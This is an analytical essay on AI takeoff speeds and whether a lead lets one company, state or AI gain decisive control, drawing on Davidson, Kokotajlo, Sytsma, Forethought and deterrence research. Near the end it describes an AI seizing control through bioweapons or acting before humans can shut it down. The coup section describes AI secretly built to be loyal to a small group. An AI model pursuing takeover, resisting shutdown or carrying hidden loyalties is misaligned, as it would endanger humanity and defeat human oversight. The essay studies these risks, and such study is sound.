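A comment on *Heretical Thoughts on AI* therefore recommends distinguishing a slow takeoff that has large economic effects from one that does not. Evidence that regulation will limit growth makes the first kind less likely, but it is not evidence of a sudden jump in capability. World output is now growing far more slowly than 19% a year, so if AI far beyond human ability arrives in the next year or two, the takeoff will probably count as fast by Christiano's test, even if each model is only slightly better than the one before.

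### Davidson's estimate

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) avoids some of these problems by measuring what AI could do instead of how fast the economy grows. He estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised it.

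His main quantity is the "effective compute" in the largest training run:

*effective compute = software quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent*

Doubling the efficiency of algorithms therefore counts the same as doubling computing power. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to perform 20% of them, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years, a simple estimate that he then refines.

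| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with people doing all the research | 8 |
| Full model, with people doing all the research | 12 |
| Full model, with AI automating more of the research as it improves | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with different assumptions | 3 |

The full model's additional bottlenecks lengthen the takeoff, and AI's help with research then shortens it. The simulations give a lower median partly because, in some of them, AI research is easier to automate than other work. They also exclude combinations of assumptions that contradict each other, such as AI that is easy to develop but has a very large gap to cross.

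Takeoff lasts less than ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than twelve years in another tenth. Davidson's own estimate, which allows for things the model leaves out, has the same median of three years but a wider range. He thinks superintelligence would probably follow less than a year after the end of this period. Bostrom would start measuring takeoff at about the point where Davidson stops, so they could give very different lengths for the same events.

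Davidson assumes that AI improves continuously with research effort, so his model is not evidence that progress will be continuous. It does show how short a continuous takeoff could be if AI speeds up its own development. The model does not include training data as a separate input or account for delays in deploying new systems.

His three-year figure is now mainly of historical interest. Newer models include the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will greatly surpass the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. It originally put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed partial automation would speed up research less. The group shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. The model's milestones are more closely tied to the feedback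 loop that could open a gap between AI companies than milestones based on a share of all tasks in the economy.

### Continuous progress with one developer

Even if Christiano is right that progress will be continuous, there could still be only one winner. One company could make all the important advances, improving its AI by a few per cent every month. Each system would follow a slightly weaker one that had almost as large an effect, but the same company would own both. As it sold their services, world output might double in four years and then in one, while the company came to control most of the economy. This takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition, but it would produce a singleton if nobody could resist the company.

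Christiano's argument therefore supports a multipolar outcome only if several developers are at similar points on the curve. He expects competition to ensure this, because many companies will invest in anything so profitable. Yudkowsky thought this assumed too much, because it requires that nobody could spend $1 billion on the approach that leads to powerful AI before someone else had spent $100 million on it. He argued that new technologies often come from a neglected corner of a large field. The world was spending far more on other forms of transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, but that spending did not produce a close competitor to them.

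When Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to the Wright brothers later that month, Christiano said that making something valuable usually takes many pieces of knowledge. A small team could get ahead in flight because the first aeroplanes were worth little and few people were working on them. He had made a similar point about the atomic bomb, which came from a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. If he is right, a tiny group is less likely to surprise everyone, but a very rich company or government could still take the lead.

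Heavy investment does not always end a company's lead, either. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano estimated that Nvidia's lead let it sell its graphics chips for about ten times what they cost to make, and he predicted that competitors would erode this markup. During the previous year, he had moved most of his Nvidia investment into other chip companies, which had risen by 50% while Nvidia rose by 70%. Nvidia kept its lead in AI chips for years afterwards, although chips were improving steadily and its competitors had plenty of money.

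A sudden jump, however, does not necessarily put one developer ahead. If a university published a method that immediately made any AI system ten times as capable, progress would be discontinuous, but all the leading developers could start using the method the same day.

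## How a head start grows or shrinks as progress speeds up

Developers are rarely exactly level, so somebody will probably be ahead when AI starts to speed up its own development. Whether that lead then grows depends partly on whether we measure it as a length of time, a ratio of capabilities, or the number of ideas only the leader has. When progress accelerates, the lead can grow by one measure and shrink by another.

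### Two projects on the same curve

Suppose two projects share nothing and improve in the same way, but one lags the other by a time *L*. If capability doubles every *D*, the leader is always 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower.

| Doubling time | Capability ratio with a six-month lead | Capability ratio with a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.3 |
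| 3 months | 4 | 1.6 |
| 1 month | 64 | 4 |

The two-month column may be closer to reality, since the AI Futures Project has judged that the top American companies are 0–2 months apart, less than the 3–9 months it assumed in its scenario AI 2027. But even a very short lead can matter a lot if progress is fast enough, as the fifty minutes do in Yudkowsky's example.

With a constant doubling time, the ratio never changes. It grows only if doublings get faster. In the extreme case, capability is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date and *T* is the date at which the leader's capability would become infinite. The follower would get there a time *L* later, so the ratio between them is:

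*capability ratio = 1 + L/(T − t)*

A six-month lead makes the leader 1.25 times as capable two years before *T*, twice as capable six months before, 7 times as capable one month before and about 27 times as capable one week before. Physical limits would make the formula useless at some point before *T*.

Chan and colleagues report estimates of research returns that give a similar pattern. In their equation, the ratio is the same expression raised to the power 1/(*λ* − *β*), and this exponent is about 2.6 with their average values. Suppose two companies fully automate their research six months apart, and the first doubling takes each of them 4.5 months. The leader is 2.6 times as capable when the follower starts, 4.9 times as capable six months later and 35 times as capable five months after that.

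The follower reaches every level exactly six months after the leader, so the lead in time stays at six months. The capability gap grows because the leader makes more progress in each successive six months.

If percentage growth in capability slows, the relative gap shrinks instead. This would happen if research got harder quickly enough that capability grew with the square of time. A leader with a six-month head start would be four times as capable as the follower at the end of the leader's first year, but only about 1.2 times as capable after five years.

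*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a common belief that once AI does most or all AI research, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. If two projects follow the same growth curve, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows only if progress accelerates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that, according to past estimates for software, progress does not accelerate with a fixed amount of research labour unless there are additional feedback loops. Even if progress did accelerate, the follower would not fall further behind in time unless the projects were on different curves, for example because the leader had more chips.

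### A gradual takeoff with one winner

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one project could win even in the kind of takeoff Christiano expects. Kokotajlo started from Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

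Hanson objects that a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish them. Every project can use its own secrets and everything public, so the one with the most secrets can use more ideas than any other, even though the others together discover far more. This reply works as long as the others don't pool their secrets. Kokotajlo thought a coalition would find pooling harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

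His argument also depended on a project being able to keep its secrets for years. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because people and institutions would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. He thought a project could run for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government, without selling its discoveries. At the time, DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing something like a billion dollars a year. Britain had tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading, but he thought a single AI project would leak much less than a whole economy. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

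In his illustration, the leader starts a year ahead and its lead narrows to six months. He equates those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, the correct figure is 5 to 50 years. The lead therefore meets his 30-year standard only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

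Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused leads measured in unshared ideas with leads measured in time.

Suppose the world discovers 10 ideas a year and the leader is three years ahead, so it has 30 ideas that nobody else has. If discovery speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the others can find those 30 ideas in 0.3 years, so the leader's advance in time shrinks by 90% even though it is still 30 ideas ahead.

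Acceleration does not make a decisive advantage easier to reach either. By his assumption, such an advantage takes a 30-year lead at the old speed, or 300 ideas. At ten times the speed, it takes a three-year lead, which is still 300 ideas. The leader has only 30 ideas at either speed.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart when they reach full speed. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its own progress and gets the other 90% from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration. The distance between the cars then grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks sharply. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would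 be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

The crucial quantity is therefore the leader's share of all progress. The table below is derived from Kokotajlo's assumptions but does not appear in his review. In the table, the leader starts with 30 secret ideas and needs 300. It keeps a fixed share of the world's new ideas to itself, everyone else publishes everything, and nothing leaks.

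| Share of new ideas that the leader discovers and keeps | New ideas worldwide before it has 300 secrets | Time at 100 ideas a year | Time at 1,000 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,700 | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 900 | 9 years | 11 months |
| 90% | 300 | 3 years | 4 months |

Faster discovery shortens the wait but doesn't change the number of new ideas required, so the outcome depends on how many ideas there are to discover during the takeoff. If there are 1,000, which is a century's worth at the original speed, the leader ends up with 130 secrets if it keeps 10% of them, 330 if it keeps 30% and 930 if it keeps 90%. It needs to keep at least 27%. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The two percentages are close partly by coincidence, because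 with 3,000 ideas to discover, 9% would be enough.

Rivals can keep secrets too. If the leader keeps 30% of new ideas to itself and the runner-up keeps 20%, the gap between them grows by only 10 ideas for every 100 discovered. Two companies that each kept 40% would stay level, although both would pull away from everybody else. When a few large companies do most of the research, the difference between the leader's share and the runner-up's matters more than the size of the leader's share.

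The target of 300 ideas is the weakest part of this calculation. Kokotajlo only guessed that the time lead needed for a decisive advantage shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress, and he called his model "a bit janky". When a reader suggested that an advantage might depend directly on the lead in ideas, he said historical evidence would help a lot. He still thinks a decisive advantage is more likely this time than in the past.

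### If copying speeds up too

In Kokotajlo's model, an idea is either secret or immediately available to everyone. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's study of agreements to pause AI development, assumes that ideas spread gradually:

*follower's speed = a + δG*

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the capability gap, and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, so the follower gains more from copying when the gap is wider.

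For example, suppose the gap is 30 points, the follower's own research adds 1 point a month, and copying closes 13% of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower gains 4.9 points a month. At that speed it would reach the leader's present level in about six months. But if the leader stopped, the follower would have less to copy each month, and catching up would take about twelve months.

If the leader instead keeps moving at a steady speed *ν*, the gap settles at (*ν* − *a*)/*δ*. At that gap, the follower's research and copying together match the leader's progress. Suppose the leader gains 5 points a month and the follower's own research still adds 1. The table shows what happens if both begin to research ten times as fast.

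| | Gap settles at | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Original speeds | 31 points | 6 months |
| Research ten times as fast, copying unchanged | 308 points | 6 months |
| Research and copying both ten times as fast | 31 points | 19 days |

If copying speeds up as much as research, the leader's unshared progress stays the same size but its lead in time shrinks sharply, as in Kokotajlo's review. If copying doesn't speed up at all, the leader stays six months ahead and those months become ten times as valuable, as he expected in 2019. His claim about leaks and spying therefore matters more than his review suggests. A reader argued in the comments that leaks and spying depend on social processes that may not speed up with technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would help enough.

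In Gan's main example, a follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If these figures are right, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. But the figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured the 81%. A simpler version of the calculation gives 94% for a follower four months behind and 58% for one eight months behind.

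Gan also simulates a pause in which both sides stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it by secretly resuming research falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. As in Kokotajlo's correction, a fixed gap in capability is worth less time when research gets faster.

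### Secrecy, sales and staff

A leader can increase its share of progress by hiding its work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that could agree to slow down and that see each other's internal systems only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rivals respond.

However, a project that keeps its work secret may lose the improvements others would have built on it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how much further improvement each improvement causes, after allowing for research getting harder. Suppose that an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.9 times as much further improvement there during the next development cycle, and 0.2 times as much at the other. The total is 1.1 times the original improvement, so the laboratories' combined improvement grows each cycle, while the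 difference between them shrinks by 30% per cycle. If they stopped sharing, each improvement would lead to only 0.9 times as much, and improvements would get smaller each cycle. But if each laboratory could get 1.1 times as much on its own, the difference between them would grow by 10% per cycle.

In Burtsev's simulations, a head start can grow or shrink. The gaps between three closed laboratories gradually widen. Three laboratories that share a lot get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed ones, even though they put in 20% less effort. Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, so only the direction of the effect is informative. It suggests that a leader may have to choose between moving faster and staying further ahead.

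Selling AI also has mixed effects on a leader's head start. Customers can train their own models on a leading model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that this lets a developer approach the leaders' general abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The leaders could prevent this by keeping their best models for themselves or for selected customers, but they would give up usage data and revenue that helps them buy chips and attract staff.

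These benefits of selling can be large enough to widen a lead that would otherwise shrink. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), models two blocs of countries in which better AI leads to wider use and wider use leads to better AI. Suppose the leader's advantages in quality and in use would each shrink by 20% a year on their own. They will grow together if each adds more than 20% of its own size to the other every year. In the simulations, this loop rarely produced an extreme lead by itself, usually because the leader ran short of chips. It accounted for 2 of the extreme leads, while 80 others arose because the leader used its higher income to buy more chips and the shortage then held back its poorer rival.

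Followers can also learn from public information and from people who change jobs. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But researchers also move from followers to leaders, and the richest companies can pay the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would have to train a new model, which might take three months. If capability doubled every month, the leader would become eight times as capable in that time.

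Theft is different because a thief can take everything at once. Suppose the leader keeps 30% of the world's new ideas to itself and somebody steals all its secrets every two years. If the world discovers 100 ideas a year, the leader never has more than 60 secrets. At 1,000 ideas a year, it has 600 just before each theft, twice the number Kokotajlo assumes it needs for a decisive lead. So thefts that are frequent enough to prevent a decisive lead today may not prevent one during a takeoff, unless they also become more frequent. Kokotajlo thought new technology might make spying easier or harder.

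### Computing power and harder ideas

Once AI does most of the research, a company's share of progress depends heavily on its share of the world's chips. Epoch AI considers computing power the main factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier. It also points out that the leaders can run more copies of better AI researchers, which could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

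Gan assumes that four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast, so ten times as much makes it about 3.2 times as fast. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would then fall about eight months further behind each year if it copied nothing. But Epoch AI finds that models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by a roughly constant time, even though their developers have fallen further behind in computing power. Copying is a plausible explanation, because in Gan's equation it makes the gap settle at a fixed size.

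Gan also compares ways of slowing a follower down. In the main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Halving the rate of copying raises this to 14.9 months, and slowing the follower's own research by 25% raises it to 13.5. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even without copying anything. Security therefore protects a lead much better against a rival that is short of chips than against one that is not.

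The remaining factor is that ideas get harder to find. Kokotajlo told a reader that he had not specifically tried to include this in his model. If the growing difficulty slows progress, the capability gap shrinks even though the follower is still just as far behind in time. In Burtsev's model this eventually happens with any fixed approach to AI, because improvements get harder without limit as the approach nears its ceiling. The leader slows down first and the follower closes in, until somebody finds a new approach. Difficulty also makes copying more attractive, as long as copying an idea remains easier than discovering it.

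The reader also suggested that different abilities would improve in bursts at different times. One developer might then be ahead in programming and another in biology, so no single number would describe the lead.

### Does a longer head start help?

Sytsma's simulations also test how much the length of a head start matters. The most important number in the model is *λ*, which measures how an existing gap in AI quality affects its own growth. If *λ* is −0.14, the gap halves about every five years when nothing else affects it. If *λ* is 0.5, the gap grows faster as it widens, and a leader whose AI is twice as good has AI four times as good after 1.4 years and 16 times as good after 2.8.

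Sytsma simulated 20 years with head starts ranging from 3 to 24 months. When investment responded quickly to differences in productivity, the length of the head start barely affected how often the leader's advantage faded, which happened in 20–22% of simulations. But a longer head start made the advantage grow sooner. The leader reached a hundredfold income advantage in 46% of simulations with a 3-month head start and in 62% with a 24-month one.

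The gap grew in about 80% of the simulations, but that figure is not an estimate of how likely the gap is to grow in reality. Sytsma drew *λ* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and in this model any positive value makes the gap grow. Five eighths of the simulations were therefore bound to diverge, regardless of the other parameters.

The upper limit of 0.5 depends on the quantity that also mattered most in Kokotajlo's correction. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that automated research would make software progress 3 to 6 times as fast, and uses a value of 4. Software quality is already growing by about 1.4 a year in logarithmic terms, so the speed-up adds three times that amount. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can:

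*3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.5*

This calculation gives the amount by which the gap would widen each year, but Sytsma multiplies it by the size of the existing gap, which exaggerates the growth of a lead once the leader's AI is more than about 2.7 times as good. The assumption that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader is also a simplification. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be about 0.1, and a leader whose AI was twice as good would need about seven years, instead of 1.4, to widen that lead to four times as good.

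## When a lead gives one actor control, and when it does not

The last two steps in the argument for a single winner are that a large enough lead gives an actor a decisive strategic advantage, and that the actor then uses it. This advantage is hard to get because the leader must be able to overcome everyone else's defences, including those of states with nuclear weapons. An actor whose AI is four times as good as its rival's therefore does not necessarily control the rival.

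### Why a leader might hold back

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives several reasons why a government or company might not use a decisive advantage. People are usually reluctant to gamble everything they have, because extra resources matter less to them the more they already own. They also follow moral rules, or settle for an outcome that is good enough. And they are wary of drastic steps they could not reverse, because they know that revolutions often disappoint the revolutionaries.

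A group also has to worry about its own members. In Bostrom's example, 60 members of a group of 100 could seize power from the other 40, but 35 of the 60 could then exclude the remaining 25, and so on, so all 100 have a reason to leave the existing rules alone. The harm required to take control can also deter an actor with a lead. Conquering the world with atomic bombs in the late 1940s would have meant killing an enormous number of people.

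Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI might lack most of these restraints. If it valued every extra unit of territory equally, it would accept any gamble that gave it more territory on average. It might predict the results of a takeover better than people could, and a unified agent would have no factions to fear. Better technology would also weaken the restraints on human leaders. A state that could disarm everyone else without killing anyone would be more tempted than the United States was in 1945.

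An AI need not have such goals. Its developers may train it to obey them, in which case people still make the decision.

### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons are probably the largest obstacle to domination by a state with better AI. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), two researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue that a state can resist a much stronger opponent as long as it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States cannot force Russia to give up anything it considers vital. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power but have had little success coercing it.

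A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested that an AI controlling more than half of world output could probably conquer the rest by ordinary military force. If so, it would not need a larger economic advantage than that. But the North Korean case suggests that no economic advantage is certain to be enough while a rival can still retaliate.

To remove this protection, a leader would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry orders to them, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. AI could help with all of these, for example by combining data from thousands of sensors to track submarines, or by recognising missile trucks in satellite images. But the rival can respond cheaply with decoys, or with netting over its roads. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing just one could be disastrous.

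Winter-Levy and Lalwani think even a first strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal would not give the attacker control. The remaining 5% could still devastate the attacker's cities, and few leaders would accept that risk. Leaders might also hold back for ethical and political reasons, as the United States did when only it had atomic bombs.

Destroying the whole arsenal is much harder than destroying most of it. Suppose the rival has 300 missiles, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all 300 is only about 5%. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.98% chance of destroying each one.

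A cyberattack on the command network might stop all the missiles at once, which would change the calculation. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to make a difference. But a state could not test such an attack on the real network without risking a war, and some countries have prepared for this kind of attack. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a response automatically.

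Some strategists would still see value in a 95% effective strike. In the full interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy describes the view, long influential in American policy, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who thinks this way could make more credible threats. Deterrence also works only if the leader values what the rival can destroy. An AI that did not care about human casualties would be harder to deter, although it would still need power stations and data centres.

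Pimpale (2026) replies in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence has lasted because overcoming it costs too much, and that AI could cut the cost. Satellites could detect moving submarines by their wakes, and underwater drones could then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down the missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate weapons could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral objection to it.

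In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the side that relies on interceptors loses the spending race. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, that side would win. But that would take a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale argues only that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold reduction would make an interceptor cost the same as a missile. A much richer attacker might still win at that price, unless its rival could add decoys for far less.

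Takeoff speed matters because rivals need time to respond. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI improves one state's capabilities faster than other states can adapt. Rivals may not notice if the leader only gets better at analysing data it already collects, but they would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and would probably have years to react. Even in a very fast takeoff, a government would need time to test its plans and reorganise its armed forces. It could save some of that time by letting AI run the armed forces, but it would first have to trust the AI to do so.

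Successfully undermining other states' deterrents would also be dangerous for the leader. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that states about to lose their ability to retaliate would take large risks to keep it.

### Sabotage and coalitions

Rivals can act before the leader is able to disarm them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which great powers threaten to sabotage any project that might let one state dominate the rest. A state might begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The threat is to stop the project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

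*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states could feasibly sabotage a rival's AI project. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. If this is right, a project could lose a large lead within days, however quickly its AI had been improving.

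Sabotage only works if a rival notices the danger in time, though. David Abecassis objected that fully automated AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs. Their reply is reasonable, but sabotage would still be least reliable in very fast takeoffs, where Bostrom thinks a single winner is most likely.

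Threats may not stop a determined state either. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the state might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection, and might push it towards less dangerous methods. This gives more reason to expect threats to delay a project than to prevent it.

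Protection could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if leading projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. If the leader had nuclear weapons, a missile strike on its data centres could start a nuclear war. The leader can also benefit from sabotage by attacking its followers' projects while its own AI strengthens its defences.

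The other actors might also combine their resources. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economic version of this. It assumes that once AI can do all work, larger economies will grow faster because they can turn more output into AI and robots. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the other countries traded with one another, together they would have 75% and would outgrow the United States. A country could outgrow such a bloc only if it started with more than half of world output.

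A coalition could become the dominant power. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so together they could outgrow everyone else. They would form a singleton only if they could make binding decisions as a group. They might also hesitate because, as Bostrom points out, a majority of the winning bloc could later exclude the minority. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or enforceable commitments might prevent this.

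Coalitions also have to act early. Using simulations in which the leader eventually earned a hundred times as much as its rival, Sytsma tested what would happen if the rival responded once the gap reached fivefold. The strongest response restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its research. It prevented the hundredfold gap within 20 years in about 93% of the cases where better AI did not directly speed up its own improvement, but in only about 12% of the cases where it did. Sytsma chose the size of these restrictions for illustration, but the results suggest that a coalition that waits for clear proof of a lead may be too late to stop an intelligence explosion, though it may still be able to stop a slower rise to dominance.

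### The time needed to build things

Even very capable AI needs machines to affect the physical world. Forethought imagines a company that has acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months left before a rival matches its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. The company could overtake the rest of the world only if its factories and robots doubled every month, which would give it $512 trillion after nine months.

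If they doubled once a year, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. Davidson, who wrote the essay, had estimated a doubling time of roughly a year for the period just after AI matches human workers. He later added that AI might do much better after a software explosion, which makes the company's success more plausible.

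A leader could save time by using other people's factories. For instance, an American AI could show German workers how to build advanced robots with the machines they already have. But the robots would then be in Germany, where other companies could study and copy them.

An actor could own most of the world's machines without governing the world. Sytsma says that the economic dominance in his model does not imply the power to coerce anyone. Winter-Levy adds that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. These wars are imperfect evidence about AI, since the United States depended on human soldiers and on voters who grew tired of the fighting. A government with robot soldiers might find it easier to keep fighting.

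### One winner without a fast takeoff

Most of these obstacles give other actors time to respond, but they may not use it. A state could come to dominate gradually and without attacking anyone. Forethought illustrates this with an equation for the output of a country or trading bloc:

*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

Here *Y₀* is its starting output and *k* sets the speed of growth. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, and they grow at first by 5% and 3.3% a year. The larger bloc has about 86% of their combined output after 18 years and 98% just before year 20, the point at which its output becomes infinite under the equation. One bloc ends up far ahead even though this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition.

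A single country would first need to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar change would give the United States about 70%. The main difficulty is that followers can grow quickly by copying. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its companies from selling many of their best products abroad, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks a bloc of democracies might do this to outgrow authoritarian states, but is unsure whether it would work.

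A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* was more confident and expected copying to be too slow to matter. Even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, in an intelligence explosion might outgrow everyone else, but only if other countries did not attack it or impose an effective blockade.

An economic lead might fade as technology approaches its limits and other countries catch up. Forethought suggests that a leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Even if every country claimed a share in proportion to its output, a country with 90% of world output would get 90% of those resources.

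Kokotajlo's review quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power might gain a large enough technological lead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Christiano did not think this was plausible for smaller entities such as companies. This narrows his disagreement with Bostrom considerably, because Bostrom expects governments to try to take over any project that seems close to success.

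Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than fighting the United States. He usually assumed that AIs the company had built or bought would already have taken over the company itself.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines a related danger, that a small group could use AI to seize a country. Anyone who tries this today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group might no longer need them. A head of state could replace them with AI openly loyal to him. Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into the AI that a government or army uses. Or a few people could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy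 and hacking.

Such a coup does not require a fast takeoff, because a government could automate its army over ten years. It would give the group control of only one state, so the rest of the world could still resist. But Forethought notes that the group could force the country's companies to stop selling technology abroad, which an elected government might be unwilling to do. A coup could therefore be the first step towards outgrowing the rest of the world.

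States might instead create a world authority by treaty. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international ban on developing more advanced AI, with members willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. An authority that enforced such a ban on every country would have some of the powers of a singleton, but would need much wider powers to meet Bostrom's definition.

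A country with a large lead has little reason to sign a treaty that mainly restrains itself. Pimpale observes that arms-control treaties have worked only when they placed similar burdens on both sides. An agreement is therefore more likely before anyone gets far ahead. A slow takeoff gives governments more time to negotiate one, so in this case it would make a single authority more likely.

An AI might also gain a decisive advantage by being only moderately better than people at something important. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala argues that we should ask which abilities an AI would need for a takeover, and how good it would have to be at each. His example is an AI that can overwhelm humanity's defences against biological weapons and is reasonably good at logistics and production. A small advantage might be enough if attack is easier than defence,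 because defenders have to succeed every time.

How capable an AI would have to be to take control depends on its goals. If it only wanted to calculate digits of pi, it might be willing to destroy civilisation. If it wanted living people to be happy, it would need a less destructive plan, which might require more ability. An AI that destroyed civilisation would also have to run its own power stations afterwards, unless it feared that people were about to shut it down and decided to risk acting without that ability. A reader added that this requirement will become easier to meet as people automate more infrastructure.

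Sotala makes a strong case that a catastrophe would not require a fast takeoff, but his case for a single winner is weaker. If progress is gradual, several AIs will probably reach a moderate level of ability at about the same time, and defenders will have similar AIs. If attack is still easier than defence, several actors might be able to destroy civilisation even if none could control the world.

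### Several winners after a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff can leave several powers if more than one project goes through it at about the same time. Suppose a second project starts its takeoff an average of three months after the first, with the same chance of starting each day until it does. If takeoff lasts a week, there is about a 7% chance that the second project starts before the first one finishes. If takeoff lasts two months, the chance is about 49%.

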